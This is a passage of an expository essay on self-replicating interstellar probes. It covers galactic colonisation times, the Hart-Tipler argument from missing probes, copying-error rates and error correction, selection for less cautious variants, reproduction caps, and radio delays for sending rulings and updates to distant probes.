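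They reached these figures by assuming that building a copy takes no time. Their probes gather matter between the stars, build the copy in flight and release it on arrival. This is much harder than mining an asteroid. If space contains one hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre, a typical density for the galaxy's disc, a probe would sweep up about 0.16 grams for each square metre of its front over 10 light years. Nearly all of it would be hydrogen and helium, which can't be made into a frame or a motor. Stopping to mine would solve the supply problem, but the probe would lose the speed it had gained from the slingshots.

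Nicholson and Forgan then extrapolated to the whole galaxy and got roughly 10 million years with slingshots and 100 million without. The first figure is plausible, since a probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light covers 100,000 light years in 10 million years. The second cannot be right, because at the speed they assumed, 0.00003 of the speed of light, a probe would take more than three billion years to cover the same distance, even without stops. Starting from the centre of the galaxy would only halve that time.

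Their simulation also shows that the front can pass some stars by. Visiting the last 1 per cent of stars added about 40 per cent to the total time under engine power and nearly tripled it with slingshots. Each star went to the first probe to claim it, and every other probe knew of the claim instantly. A distant probe could therefore claim a star just before a closer probe became free to go there. Real probes could not share information faster than light, but they might leave records at the stars they visited for later probes to read.

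Barlow's scheme avoids some of this confusion by making the probes coordinate. Each colony of machines reports to the one that sent it, and neighbouring colonies divide up the surrounding stars. The probes travel at 1 per cent of the speed of light, make hops of up to 100 light years, and need 1,000 years to build a factory and send out copies. The front moves at ten elevenths of the probes' speed and crosses the galaxy in about 11 million years. This takes 1,000 generations, a tenth as many as in the standard scenario. Barlow defined the maximum hop as the greatest distance a probe could cover with more than a 90 per cent chance of arriving. A flight of 100 light years would last 10,000 years, about 200 times as long as the Voyagers have worked so far, so his probes would have to be much more durable than those in the standard scenario.

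*Von Neumann probes* (Matloff 2022) describes the slowest launch plan. According to Centauri Dreams, a probe waits until another star passes within a light year, then sends a copy to it. For a star like the Sun, this happens about once every 500,000 years. One propulsion option is a very thin aluminium sail that swings close to the Sun and reaches about 300 kilometres per second, or one light year per thousand years. Matloff assumed that the number of occupied systems would double every 500,000 years and calculated that it would reach 68.7 billion after 18 million years.

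That calculation counts doublings but ignores distance. In 36 hops of one light year each, a probe would travel at most 36 light years, plus however far the stars had drifted. Nearby stars typically move relative to one another at about a ten-thousandth of the speed of light, so drift would add about 2,000 light years in 18 million years. The galaxy's rotation would spread the occupied stars further, but not across the whole disc in that time. At the speed of the drift alone, crossing the disc would take about a billion years.

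Waiting for a closer star would also usually take far longer than the 10,000 years a sail would need to cross 10 light years at 300 kilometres per second. The only good reason to wait would be a high risk of failure in flight. *Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan-Tipler debate*, a 2022 commentary, adds that more advanced probes launched within the next century would almost certainly overtake the slowest ones.

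### The argument from missing probes

The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so there has been time to cross it several times even if each crossing takes a billion years. Michael Hart used this comparison in 1975 to argue that the galaxy contains no other civilisations. According to Gizmodo's *Beyond Fermi's Paradox II*, he calculated that starships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could cross it in 650,000 years without stopping, or in two million years if they stopped to establish colonies. Hart's ships carried living settlers. Ornstein (1982) pointed out in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* that Tipler replaced them with machines to avoid the expense of keeping settlers alive and the risk of losing them.

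The Hart-Tipler argument, as it is now known, runs into trouble with the evidence if all four of these statements are true:

1. Other technological civilisations arose in the galaxy early enough for their probes to have reached us.
2. It is possible to build self-copying probes that keep spreading for millions of years.
3. At least one of those civilisations launched them.
4. We would have noticed if they had come here.

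Nobody has found such a probe, so at least one of the statements is false. Hart and Tipler rejected the first. An engineer who doubts that a probe can make its own chips and furnace linings could reject the second instead. The argument is therefore a test of the technical assumptions only if there are good reasons to accept the other three statements.

PBS Space Time's *Self-Replicating Robots and Galactic Domination* supports the first statement with a rough calculation. It starts with tens of billions of rocky planets with liquid water, then assumes that one in a thousand develops complex life and that one in a thousand of those produces a technological species. That gives tens of thousands of civilisations, thousands of them older than ours. Launching a probe takes only one person or group, so the programme argues that it is hard to believe none of them ever did, and concludes that there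 must have been far fewer civilisations. But nobody has measured either of the one-in-a-thousand figures, so the initial estimate of tens of thousands is uncertain.

Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, estimates how many probes should be in our solar system by multiplying four numbers:

- the number of societies that have ever existed around the galaxy's stars, including colonies, which he puts between 100,000 and 10 billion
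- the share of them that send out self-copying probes, at least a tenth
- the number of missions each sends, between one and ten
- the fraction of the galaxy that each mission reaches, at least a hundredth

The lowest values give 100 probes, and the highest give 100 billion. Wiley calls the result absurd and takes it as a measure of how much an optimist about alien civilisations has to explain. The calculation shows that modest launch rates would fill the solar system with probes if there had been many societies. It gives no independent reason to think there were many, and the answer would be zero if there had been none.

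### Reasons why probes might not have arrived

Tipler's 1982 reply to his critics, *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, divided their objections into technical ones and ones about the sociology of aliens. The sociological objections are hard to assess. A letter in the same debate in Physics Today argued that we know too little to theorise about alien societies, and that our position is like Aristotle's when he tried to build theories of physics.

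Carl Sagan and William Newman argued that sensible civilisations would not build self-copying probes because the copying might run out of control. This could explain why some civilisations held back, but probes from a single exception would be enough to fill the galaxy. Explanations that depend on every civilisation making the same choice become less likely as the number of civilisations grows. By contrast, Axel Kowald's suggestion that copying errors eventually stop the probes could apply to every civilisation, whatever the builders wanted.

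Some probes might also mutate and start eating others. Wiley replies that these predators would have trouble catching the original probes, which travel outwards at full speed. Predators that also need to stop and copy themselves could not gain on the front. Nicholson and Forgan accept this, but note that probes which stay behind in explored systems would be easier prey. This might explain why no original probes are left here, though the predators would also be self-copying machines, and we have not seen any of those either.

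The spread could also be patchy. Geoffrey Landis proposed a percolation model, in which colonies have a limited range and some never send out further missions. If too many stop, they can surround regions that nobody reaches. Wiley considers the assumptions unnatural, and Barlow argues that they fit his probes badly. Each of his branching colonies sends out more than five probes, and the colonies can tell one another about unexplored regions and send more. Machines can also use star systems that living settlers would avoid. Still, probes would leave gaps if they were unable or unwilling to go further, and the simulations assume this doesn't happen.

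Wars and economic collapse could also end a civilisation's expansion, but Wiley repeats Tipler's point that probes can outlast their builders. That applies only to autonomous probes. Barlow's probes would ask Earth every 100 years whether to continue, and would stop building copies after a thousand years without a positive answer. If a civilisation took this precaution and then disappeared, its probes might explore only a small region.

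*Fermi and Lotka* (Peacock, 2018) gives a more general reason to expect few probes. Alfred Lotka found that a small number of scientists write a large share of all papers, and that the number of scientists who wrote n papers falls roughly as 1/n². Peacock suggests that survival may follow a similar law, so that the number of species that survive n serious threats falls steeply as n increases. The same threats would limit von Neumann probes, even if their numbers could in principle grow exponentially.

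This is plausible as a warning against assuming perfect machines, but the law rests on an analogy with publishing, golf tournaments and other contests. The spread of self-copying probes depends more on whether each one leaves at least one working successor on average. Suppose each probe builds two copies and then stops, and each copy has a 60 per cent chance of arriving and reproducing. The average is then 1.2 successors, so the population can grow. A line that began with one working probe would still die out about 44 per cent of the time, mostly through bad luck in the first few generations. If the builders started with five probes, the chance of losing all five lines would be below 2 per cent. If each copy had only a 40 per cent chance, the average would be 0.8, and every line would eventually end.

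Building more copies can make up for heavy losses. A colony that sends out 1,000 probes needs only two of them to succeed for the population to double. Hazards therefore stop the spread only if they destroy probes faster than the survivors can replace them. Extra copies would not help with a fault that all of them share, such as a part that always fails after 5,000 years.

Finally, the probes may have been here, or still be here, without our noticing. Sagan and Newman suggested that they might have deliberately bypassed the solar system because of the life in it. If probes were instructed to avoid inhabited systems and correctly identified Earth as inhabited, we would find none even if the engineering worked perfectly, so their absence is evidence about their instructions as well as the machines.

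### Other galaxies

If probes could cross the Milky Way so quickly, they might also have reached us from other galaxies. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) examine how civilisations could spread between galaxies. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) asks how rare such expansion must be if it has not already filled most of the universe.

Kipping's model has three inputs: how often a galaxy produces a self-spreading technology, how fast the technology travels and when the first launches become possible. A galaxy changes permanently when such a technology starts to spread inside it or when the expanding front of one arrives from outside. If the universe were not expanding, the expected number of outside fronts reaching a given galaxy would grow as λu³T⁴, where λ is the launch rate per galaxy, u the speed and T the time since launches became possible.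 Each front fills a sphere, which gives the factor u³T³, and launches accumulate over time, which adds another factor of T. The full calculation includes cosmic expansion, which slows the fronts.

He first assumes that launches became possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, which allows about as long for intelligence to develop as it took on Earth. If fronts move at a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full by now if about one galaxy in a million had ever produced a launch. If launches instead became possible 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, a more cautious assumption based on the oldest known rocky planets, the required share rises to one in 240,000. With the earlier start and fronts moving at almost the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough.

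Kipping deliberately leaves out engineering details and differences in behaviour. In the model, a front leaves each galaxy at once and keeps going at the same speed for ever. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away. A probe travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 25 million years to get there, with hardly any material on the way to replace worn parts. The model shows how far technology could spread if somebody solved this problem, but it provides no evidence that anybody can.

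It also assumes that a region stops producing observers like us once a front has passed. That assumption holds for machines that take planets apart, but not for probes that take a few measurements, mine an asteroid and leave everything else alone. If such probes had filled the universe, we could still be here. Kipping's limits therefore apply to aggressive expansion and are little help in judging whether self-copying is possible.

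Even for aggressive expansion, it is hard to know how much we can infer from our existence. Observers can only appear where no front has yet arrived, so they would find themselves in an untouched region whether such regions were common or rare. Kipping considers two rules for reasoning about this. One is the self-sampling assumption, which says we should reason as if we were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist. Under this rule, we can infer very little from our existence about how full the universe is.

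The self-indication assumption gives more weight to hypotheses with more observers. Kipping supposes that civilisations appear in proportion to the launch rate, λ, and that the untouched share of the universe is e^(−kλ), where k depends on the speed and the time available. The number of observers is then proportional to λe^(−kλ), which is greatest when about 63 per cent of the universe is full. This maximum exists because a higher launch rate means civilisations appear more often but also leaves less room for new ones. He calls this a heuristic and notes that there is no settled theory of how to reason in such cases.

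### Quiet probes

Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, instead asks what a cautious civilisation would send. He defines a threshold at which a civilisation can use AI to run and extend its industry away from its home planet with little help from living beings. He argues that beyond this threshold some expansion becomes rational, because a small chance of losing everything can justify a cheap backup. The backup is worth its cost, c, when pV > c, where V is the value of survival and p is the probability of a catastrophe that the civilisation would survive only with a backup.

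He envisions an expansion that would be hard to see, using 10-kilogram probes that travel at 1 per cent of the speed of light, communicate rarely and leave living worlds alone. Each would need about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. The first civilisation would send one probe a year for 10,000 years, one for each of the roughly 10,000 targets he counts within 100 light years. If each successful probe produced two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion outposts within a few million years.

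The energy figure covers only accelerating the probe, not stopping it or building anything at its destination. A 10-kilogram probe would also have to do a job for which Freitas allowed 443 tonnes of machinery. Ivliev says full self-replication is unnecessary, since probes could repair themselves, reuse old parts and make only some new ones. Mature outposts could supply the missing parts, but only if at least some outposts had full closure.

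Ivliev gives four possible explanations for the lack of evidence. Perhaps no civilisation crossed the threshold early enough and close enough to reach us, or those that did expanded more sparsely than expected. Their probes might be here but too faint for us to detect, or some universal ethical or social constraint might prevent even quiet missions. He prefers the first explanation because it does not require many civilisations to hide or agree.

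Ivliev's first explanation is indeed the simplest, but his model makes it harder to establish. If successful probes are small, inactive for long periods and designed to avoid attention, we should not expect to have found them yet. Ivliev recommends looking for small artefacts on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits, and says that such searches are still underdeveloped. Finding nothing in a thorough search of those places would be much better evidence for his first explanation than the present lack of discoveries.

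### Does the absence count against the engineering?

Suppose that N earlier civilisations had enough time to spread probes through the galaxy, and that each independently had a probability q of launching them if the engineering worked. The chance that none did is then (1 − q)^N. With q at 1 per cent, this is about 90 per cent for ten civilisations and 0.004 per cent for a thousand. If the engineering did not work, the chance would be 100 per cent in both cases.

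For someone already confident that there had been a thousand such civilisations, the absence of probes would be a strong reason to doubt either the engineering or the assumed launch probability. It would be a very weak reason if there had been only ten, and if we are the first, it is no evidence about whether we could build a probe.

The quality of our searches also matters. If probes had reached the solar system but we had only a one in ten chance of finding them by now, there would be a 90 per cent chance that we had found nothing. Adding more alien civilisations to the calculation would not change that chance unless they also made the probes easier to find.

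Ellery is confident that self-replication is close, and reasons that any other technological species would develop it too. The lack of evidence that any has done so would then mean that few or no such species exist. A sceptic about the engineering could conclude from the same lack of evidence that the machines do not work. Centauri Dreams, discussing a 2011 paper by John Mathews, mentions an intermediate possibility that self-copying probes may be harder and more expensive to develop than people expect, particularly because of their energy needs.

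The absence of probes cannot settle this disagreement or show which part would fail. A furnace that nobody can reline and a computer that fails after a few centuries would both leave the solar system without probes. An experiment like NASA's proposed Fertility Test would test self-copying directly.

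## Whether the instructions survive repeated copying

By the time probes reached the far side of the galaxy, their ancestors would have copied the mission instructions about 10,000 times. In von Neumann's design, the constructor (A), copier (B) and controller (C) handle reproduction, and D covers everything else, including the mission instructions. An error in the description of A, B or C will usually produce a probe that cannot reproduce, so the error disappears with it. An error in the criterion for judging places, which is part of D, may produce a probe that mines, builds and launches as well as its parent did and passes the error on to all its descendants.

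The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* put this in symbols. Suppose an error on the tape turns the description of D into that of a slightly different part, D′. The machine is then A + B + C + D + φ(A + B + C + D′), and it produces A + B + C + D′ + φ(A + B + C + D′). The first machine still has the original D, so it may behave normally. Its descendants have D′ and copy the altered description accurately.

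According to a speaker interviewed by Web of Stories, von Neumann remarked that random changes to his machines' instruction tape are usually lethal but leave "a possibility of continuing reproduction with a modification of traits". Some of the letters answering Tipler in 1982 warned that radiation in space might alter the probes' programs and so change their objectives, according to Science Frontiers.

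A single flipped bit could change which moons a probe spares. Suppose a probe must leave a moon alone if it finds at least three signs of life there. In binary, three is 011. If the first bit flips, the number becomes 111, and the probe will require seven signs. It may then mine a moon that its ancestors would have spared, and the metal it gets will be just as usable.

Some other errors in D end a line of probes, because D also specifies the engines, and many have no effect. An error can last only if a probe that carries it can still reproduce, which is true of most errors in a criterion.

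### How many errors to expect

The expected number of errors in one line of probes is

E = L × G × p

where L is the length of the instructions in bits, G is the number of generations and p is the chance of an error each time a probe copies a bit. For mission instructions a billion bits long, 10,000 generations and one error per 10¹⁵ bits copied, E is 10⁹ × 10⁴ × 10⁻¹⁵, or 0.01. When E is this small, it is also roughly the chance that the line contains any error at all. About 99 lines in 100 would reach the far side of the galaxy with the original instructions.

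The result depends heavily on p. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, Ellery and Eiben discuss how to stop self-copying machines on the Moon from evolving. They call a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ desirable and give several others for comparison. The table applies each rate to the same billion bits.

| Errors per bit copied | Where this rate occurs | Errors per generation | Errors per line after 10,000 generations |
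|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | Typical spacecraft communications | 1,000 | 10 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | Human DNA | 10 | 100,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | Routinely achievable in space systems | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | Desirable for self-copying machines | 0.000001 | 0.01 |

Even the lowest rate, 10⁻¹⁵ errors per bit, looks less safe for the galaxy as a whole. If probes made a hundred billion copies, about one for each star, they would copy 10²⁰ bits of mission instructions and make about 100,000 errors. If only one error in a thousand changed how the criterion worked, there would be 100 separate changes, some early enough for many later probes to inherit them. Ellery and Eiben were considering a population of at most a million machines. At that size, a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ gives about one error across the whole population for every billion bits of instructions in each machine. By the same reasoning, a hundred billion probes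 would need a rate of 10⁻²⁰.

### What comparing copies can fix

A probe can reach such rates by storing several copies of its instructions. Suppose it keeps three and uses the majority value of each bit. If each copy independently has a chance p of being wrong at that bit, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3p² − 2p³, or about 3p² when p is small. If p is one in a billion, this chance is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸, and the expected number of errors per line falls from 10,000 to 0.00003.

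A hundred billion probes would still make about 300 errors in total. With five copies, an error would get through only if three were wrong at the same bit, which has a probability of about 10p³, or 10⁻²⁶. The expected number of errors in the whole galaxy is then one millionth. Ellery and Eiben suggest five copies for their lunar machines, following the example of the Space Shuttle's five computers.

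Storing whole copies of the instructions wastes memory. An error-correcting code instead adds a smaller number of check bits, calculated from the data, that show where an error is. A simple Hamming code adds three check bits to every four bits of data and can correct any single error among the seven. Reed-Solomon codes can repair a run of bits damaged by a scratch or a burst of interference. Engineers can nest one code inside another to make the error rate as low as they like, and the extra memory grows much more slowly than the error rate falls.

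These calculations assume that the copies fail independently. A radiation storm could damage all five at once, and a faulty reading head could misread every copy at the same point in the instructions. Builders can reduce these risks by keeping the copies far apart and reading them with different equipment.

The copies also have to be compared often. Suppose each stored bit has a one in a billion chance of flipping in any year. If a probe left three copies alone for a thousand years, the majority would be wrong at about three bits in 10¹². If it compared and repaired them every year, the majority would be wrong at about three bits in 10¹⁵ over the same period. Frequent comparison matters most in flight, when a probe might otherwise shut down its computers to save power.

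Comparing copies will not reveal a mistake the builders made, or a rule that works at home but fails somewhere new, because every copy will contain it.

Ellery and Eiben concede that codes may only slow evolution, because some error will get through eventually if the population keeps growing. As an alternative, they mention designing machines so that every mutation stops them reproducing. Researchers using Avida, a computer world of self-copying programs, have found that a program can copy itself without being able to evolve if every possible change to it is fatal.

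Applying this to a probe would remove the special weakness of D. The builders could scramble the construction plans with a key that the probe has to calculate from its complete mission instructions. If one bit of the instructions changed, the key would be wrong and the probe could not read the plans. Its line would end instead of continuing with a different criterion. Harmless errors would also end lines, but at the rates above, the probes could easily replace the losses. The probe would have to erase the readable plans after each use, because a descendant that inherited them would not need the key.

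### Errors in the machines themselves

Error-correcting codes protect a probe's stored bits. Kowald (2015) argues in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?* that its bearings, lenses and machine tools can still deteriorate from one generation to the next "without a single bit being changed". Slightly inaccurate machines make slightly inaccurate parts, and the machines built from those parts are less accurate still.

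Kowald, who works on ageing, took the idea from cell biology. Ribosomes, which make a cell's proteins, are partly made of protein themselves, so faulty ribosomes can make faultier ones. Mathematical models of this process from the 1970s have two possible outcomes. If the ribosomes are accurate enough, their error rate settles at a stable level. Below a critical accuracy, the error rate rises from generation to generation until the cell can no longer make proteins, which biologists call an error catastrophe. Living cells are normally accurate enough to avoid this.

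Errors in the parts can level off or keep growing over the generations, depending on how much of the error each generation passes on. Let eₙ be the error in the parts of generation n, a the fraction of that error that carries over into the next generation's parts, and b the new error each round of manufacturing adds. Then eₙ₊₁ = aeₙ + b. If half the error carries over and each round adds 1 per cent, the total settles at 2 per cent. If all of it carries over, the total rises by 1 percentage point every generation until something stops working.

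Kowald's own model covers only the bad outcome. A probe's condition after n generations is S(n) = qⁿ, where q is less than 1, and the time it needs to build a copy is

T(n) = k / (S(n) − S_d)

where k sets the overall speed and S_d is the condition at which building fails altogether. He supposes that each generation loses 5 per cent of its function, so q is 0.95, and sets S_d at 0.1 and k at 425. The first copy then takes 500 years. The twentieth takes about 1,600 years and the fortieth about 15,000. With stars 5 light years apart and probes flying at 1 per cent of the speed of light, the first 100 light years take 29,000 years and the next 100 take another 114,000. The expansion never gets past 225 light years, a distance it would have reached in 45,000 years without the errors.

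The 5 per cent figure is invented, but the model predicts a breakdown for any q below 1. Kowald accepts that builders could in principle make a probe accurate enough to avoid the problem, but argues that they would have no reason to. Even without errors, a probe would take 40,000 years to reach stars 200 light years away. The longest-lived animals live for one or two centuries, and he estimates that even people who did not age would die of accidents or disease after about a thousand years on average. Distant stars are also less of a military threat, and each new system is likely to add less to the builders' knowledge than the last.

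Extra accuracy would also delay the results the builders would live to see. If the probe's machines are too crude, it cannot finish a copy at all. If they are very precise, the probe rejects more parts and needs more inspection equipment, which it also has to build. An accuracy between these extremes gives the fastest first copy. Kowald argues that this accuracy is below the level needed for indefinite copying, so sensible builders would choose a probe whose copying eventually fails.

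Kowald draws this trade-off as a curve without numbers, so the fastest design might equally be accurate enough to last. The argument also works only if every civilisation thinks alike. He bases this on the finite lifespans and finite resources he expects them all to share, but people with short lives sometimes plan for their descendants, and the builders might be machines that do not age.

Ellery replies that error-correcting codes remove the danger of an error catastrophe, and that precise measurement and calibration can do the same for manufacturing. The codes alone would not answer Kowald's argument, which concerns errors in the parts. Calibration addresses those errors by reducing the fraction that carries over to the next generation. A probe that checks its tools against gauges inherited from its parent also inherits the wear on those gauges. It can avoid this by measuring length by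 the wavelength of light from a particular kind of atom, which is the same at every star and never wears out. Nobody has shown that a whole factory could stay this accurate for thousands of generations, but Kowald gives no reason to think it impossible.

Poor manufacturing could also change a probe's verdicts while its instructions stayed the same. A line of probes might make methane detectors that were a little less sensitive in each generation. Mining and building do not depend on these detectors, so the probes would keep reproducing while missing more and more of the methane they were instructed to look for. Each probe would need to test its detectors on samples of known composition and treat a failed test as seriously as a broken furnace.

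### Errors that make a probe faster

A random error could change the probe's three required signs of life to seven, or to one (001), which would make the probe more cautious. Selection would then act on these variants, because some leave more descendants than others. A probe that requires seven signs can mine more moons and spends less time searching for one. A probe that requires only one has to pass over places its relatives would use, so it may take longer to reproduce or fail to do so at all. Over many generations, selection would therefore tend to favour less cautious probes, even if errors in both directions were equally common.

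In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson works out where this kind of selection would lead. The paper covers interstellar colonists in general, whether machines or living things. He assumes that their values vary or can mutate, that colonies act independently, and that nobody can enforce a claim to a star before arriving there. He argues that if expansion continues long enough under these conditions, the colonists at the front will be those who travel at the highest average speed they can sustain.

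He argues from N, the number of craft, or "seeds", that each colony launches, and A, the number it has to launch, on average, for one to survive the journey. Each colony then has N/A successors on average. Suppose N/A is greater than one at the front. Some colonies could launch earlier, with fewer seeds, and still maintain their numbers while pulling ahead of everyone else. They would become the new front, and others could then overtake them in the same way. This ends only when N/A has fallen to one and no change of strategy would increase the front's speed, x/T, where x is the length of a hop and T the length of a generation. At that point, on average, only one seed from each colony at the front survives to found another.

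The colonists do not need to want this outcome, because those who stop to do something else are no longer at the front. But if every probe has the same instructions and copies them perfectly, there are no variants for selection to act on. Hanson himself writes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008) that our descendants' behaviour in such a situation depends on how strongly they coordinate. Builders can use good error correction to impose that coordination on their own probes, but not on anyone else's.

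One reply to Hanson is that probes with other aims can spread as fast as the rest and turn to those aims once there are no more stars to claim. Even with the magnetic storage of Freitas's 1980 design, a billion bits of mission instructions would add only about a kilogram to the probe. The race also has an end, because the expansion of the universe puts very distant galaxies permanently out of reach. A tiny difference in speed therefore does not have unlimited time to grow into a large one.

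This works well for aims that can wait. Probes could cross the galaxy first and build habitats or observatories afterwards, if they kept their instructions intact and could hold on to the stars they had reached. An order not to mine inhabited places is different, because a probe has to obey it before it reproduces. If it postponed the search for life until the expansion was over, it would already have mined the places it was supposed to check.

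The delay may put careful probes at little disadvantage against a distant rival. Suppose they spend ten years looking for life before they mine, which lengthens a generation in the standard scenario from 600 years to 610. If careful and hasty probes set out at the same time from opposite ends of a line of stars, the careful ones would still reach 49.6 per cent of the stars first.

A hasty variant that arose among the careful probes near home would be a bigger problem, because it would have the whole galaxy ahead of it. After six million years, it would have travelled 100,000 light years and the careful probes about 98,400. The hasty probes would reach the last 1,600 light years first, and could also spread sideways into other regions before the careful probes arrived. Builders who want the probes at the front of the expansion to be careful therefore need much more accurate copying than builders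 whose aims can be met later.

### Copying without limit

The most extreme change would be for a probe to keep making copies until it ran out of material. Carl Sagan and William Newman argued in 1983 that self-copying probes would do this. Ellery reports their calculation that the probes would consume the galaxy within 150 generations, over about a million years. There would be about 10⁴⁷ probes, which would then start to consume one another. To reach that number, the probes would have to roughly double in each generation.

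The galaxy's mass is roughly 10⁴² kilograms, so 10⁴⁷ probes would have about 10 milligrams of matter each. Larger probes would run out of material before reaching that number. Distance would also slow the growth in their numbers. According to Centauri Dreams, Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher copying rate than Tipler had. The figure of 10⁴⁷ describes what would happen if probes kept copying without stopping at every star they reached, whereas Tipler's probes make a few copies and then do something else. Freitas answered in 1983 that the incomplete record of observations can at best rule out civilisations with greedy, highly visible technology.

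In *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*, Ellery told Universe Today that he questioned how realistic runaway copying was, because machines can spread only as far as their resources allow, but he still thinks designers should prevent it. On the Moon, he and Eiben would make the machines depend on sodium and chlorine from Earth and on metals from a central depot, so that operators could cut off either supply. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) accepts that this would not work for an interstellar probe, which has to find all its own materials.

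Ellery proposes instead to build a limit into the probe's memory. Most human cells can divide only about 50 times, because the protective ends of their chromosomes, called telomeres, get shorter at each division. The probe similarly has a tail of blank memory cells attached to its instructions. Before making a copy, it removes one cell from its own tail, and it gives the copy a tail of the same reduced length. A probe with no tail left cannot reproduce. Ellery prefers removing a physical part to changing a number in software because it is more robust.

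If every machine, old and new, makes r copies in each round, the population after i rounds is (1 + r)ⁱ. With two copies each, 13 rounds produce about 1.6 million machines. For the galaxy, Ellery suggests 24 rounds, for a total of 424 billion machines. His formula gives 282 billion, but either total is more than one machine per star.

The probes could not reach most of those stars. In 24 hops of 10 light years, a line of probes travels at most 240 light years, and only about 200,000 stars lie within that distance. To cross the galaxy, the line would need a tail 10,000 cells long, which would allow so many rounds of copying that the cap would place no practical limit on the population. Builders who want to explore the galaxy would have to limit the population another way. They could allow each probe two copies in its lifetime and forbid it to build at a star that another probe already occupies.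 The number of probes could then grow only as they reached new stars.

Ellery's design also needs a second counter to stop each machine after two copies per round. He warns that if this counter fails, the result is like cancer, in which cells escape the normal limits on division. As a last defence, he would store a computer virus that activates when a machine starts a third copy. He considered having the virus set every connection in the machine's neural networks to zero, but metal whiskers might grow across the gaps and reconnect the circuits. Instead, the virus would make the networks output only their own settings, leaving the machine unable to build.

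### Whether a cap would last

A cap on reproduction creates unusually strong selection for probes that lose it, because they keep reproducing after their relatives have all stopped. This is a much larger advantage than being slightly faster. A probe without a cap may be slow and badly made and still have more descendants than all its relatives together. One such failure could defeat the cap, so the builders have to consider the chance that it fails in any probe in the population.

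Suppose a counter has a one in a million chance of failing permanently each time a probe makes a copy. With a single counter, failure would be almost certain in a population of billions. With three separate counters, any of which could stop the probe, the chance of all three failing in the same copy is one in 10¹⁸, but they could also fail one at a time. A probe with one broken counter would behave normally and pass the fault on, and one of its descendants could lose the second counter many generations later. Cancer often develops in much the same way, as a series of mutations disables one safeguard after another.

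Three counters would make a short cap fairly safe, but a galaxy-wide cap would still be likely to fail. Over G generations, the chance that a line loses a particular counter is about G in a million, and the chance that it loses all three is the cube of that. After 24 generations, the chance of losing all three is about 1.4 in 10¹⁴, so even among 282 billion machines, the expected number without any working counter is only 0.004. After 10,000 generations, the chance is one in a million, and a galaxy with a hundred billion probes would probably contain many with no limit left.

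Probes could test every counter before each launch and not copy themselves if any had failed. Faults could then no longer build up unnoticed, as long as the test itself kept working. The builders could protect the test the same way they protect the criterion, by scrambling the plans so that a probe without a valid test could not read how to build another.

A reader of Centauri Dreams compared self-copying machines to tame animals, which stay tame because people keep choosing which ones breed. Nobody would be making that choice for probes thousands of light years from home, but the probes could do some of the selection themselves. Neighbours could exchange their mission instructions by radio, compare them and refuse to help any probe whose version differed. With stars 10 light years apart, each exchange would take 20 years. These comparisons would catch errors that arose recently in one line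 of descent. If all the probes in a region descended from the same faulty copy, their instructions would match, and they would discover the mistake only by checking against more distantly related probes.

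## What distance prevents the builders from deciding

Accurate copying preserves the builders' mistakes along with the rest of the mission instructions. If the builders discovered a mistake after launch, or a probe found something its criterion did not cover, they could try to help by radio. They could send a ruling on one case, such as whether the reef on a particular moon is alive, or an update that revised the general rule for every probe that received it. A ruling requires signals to cross the distance twice, once with the question and once with the answer, while an update crosses it only once because no probe has to request it.

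### Rulings and updates

A probe d light years from home waits at least 2d years for a ruling. Within 250 light years, the answer arrives during the 500 years that the probe would spend building anyway. At 5,000 light years, the answer takes 10,000 years, or about 17 generations in the standard scenario, and the front advances another 167 light years while the probe waits. If the explored region is a disc 1,000 light years thick, as densely packed with stars as the Sun's neighbourhood, the front passes about 19 million stars before the probe gets its answer.

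Updates involve much less delay because radio travels far faster than the front. If the front moves at a fraction u of the speed of light and the builders send an update s years after launch, it reaches the front su/(1 − u) years later. When u is a sixtieth, this delay is s/59 years, so a signal sent 1,000 years after launch reaches the front about 17 years later.

The front speed is an average, and the leading probe would actually be at its second stop, 20 light years from home, so the message would reach it after 20 years. It would still have 180 years of building to do, leaving plenty of time to put the new rule into its copies.

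| Distance from home (light years) | Front arrives (years after launch) | Wait for a ruling (years) | The same wait in generations | Sending date of the newest update available on arrival (years after launch) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,000 | 200 | 0.3 | 5,900 |
| 1,000 | 60,000 | 2,000 | 3 | 59,000 |
| 5,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 | 17 | 295,000 |
| 100,000 | 6 million | 200,000 | 333 | 5.9 million |

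A probe that arrives 5,000 light years from home 300,000 years after launch can carry a rule that is 5,000 years old but draws on 295,000 years of study since the launch. The builders are too far away to supervise each case, but they can keep revising the general rule. In *von Neumann probe*, Darling describes how builders could also send designs for faster engines or more sensitive instruments as their technology improves.

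This advantage shrinks as the front gets faster. The update sent after 1,000 years would take another 1,000 years to catch a front moving at half the speed of light, and 99,000 years to catch one moving at 99 per cent of it.

An update also comes too late for anything the probes have already dug up. *The most important thing we'll ever do* warns that moral errors made when we colonise space could be repeated throughout it, in a future that nobody can change much. This is too pessimistic about the rule the probes follow if their front advances slowly, because an update can still correct it, but the warning is right about the damage they have already done.

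The difference between rulings and updates also matters for Barlow's probes, which stop building if their questions to Earth go unanswered for a thousand years. Beyond 500 light years, no answer could arrive in time. Earth could keep the probes building by sending permission every century without waiting for questions. Probes at any distance would then receive permission once a century, but an order to stop would still take 5,000 years to reach a probe 5,000 light years away.

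### What a probe needs before it can accept an update

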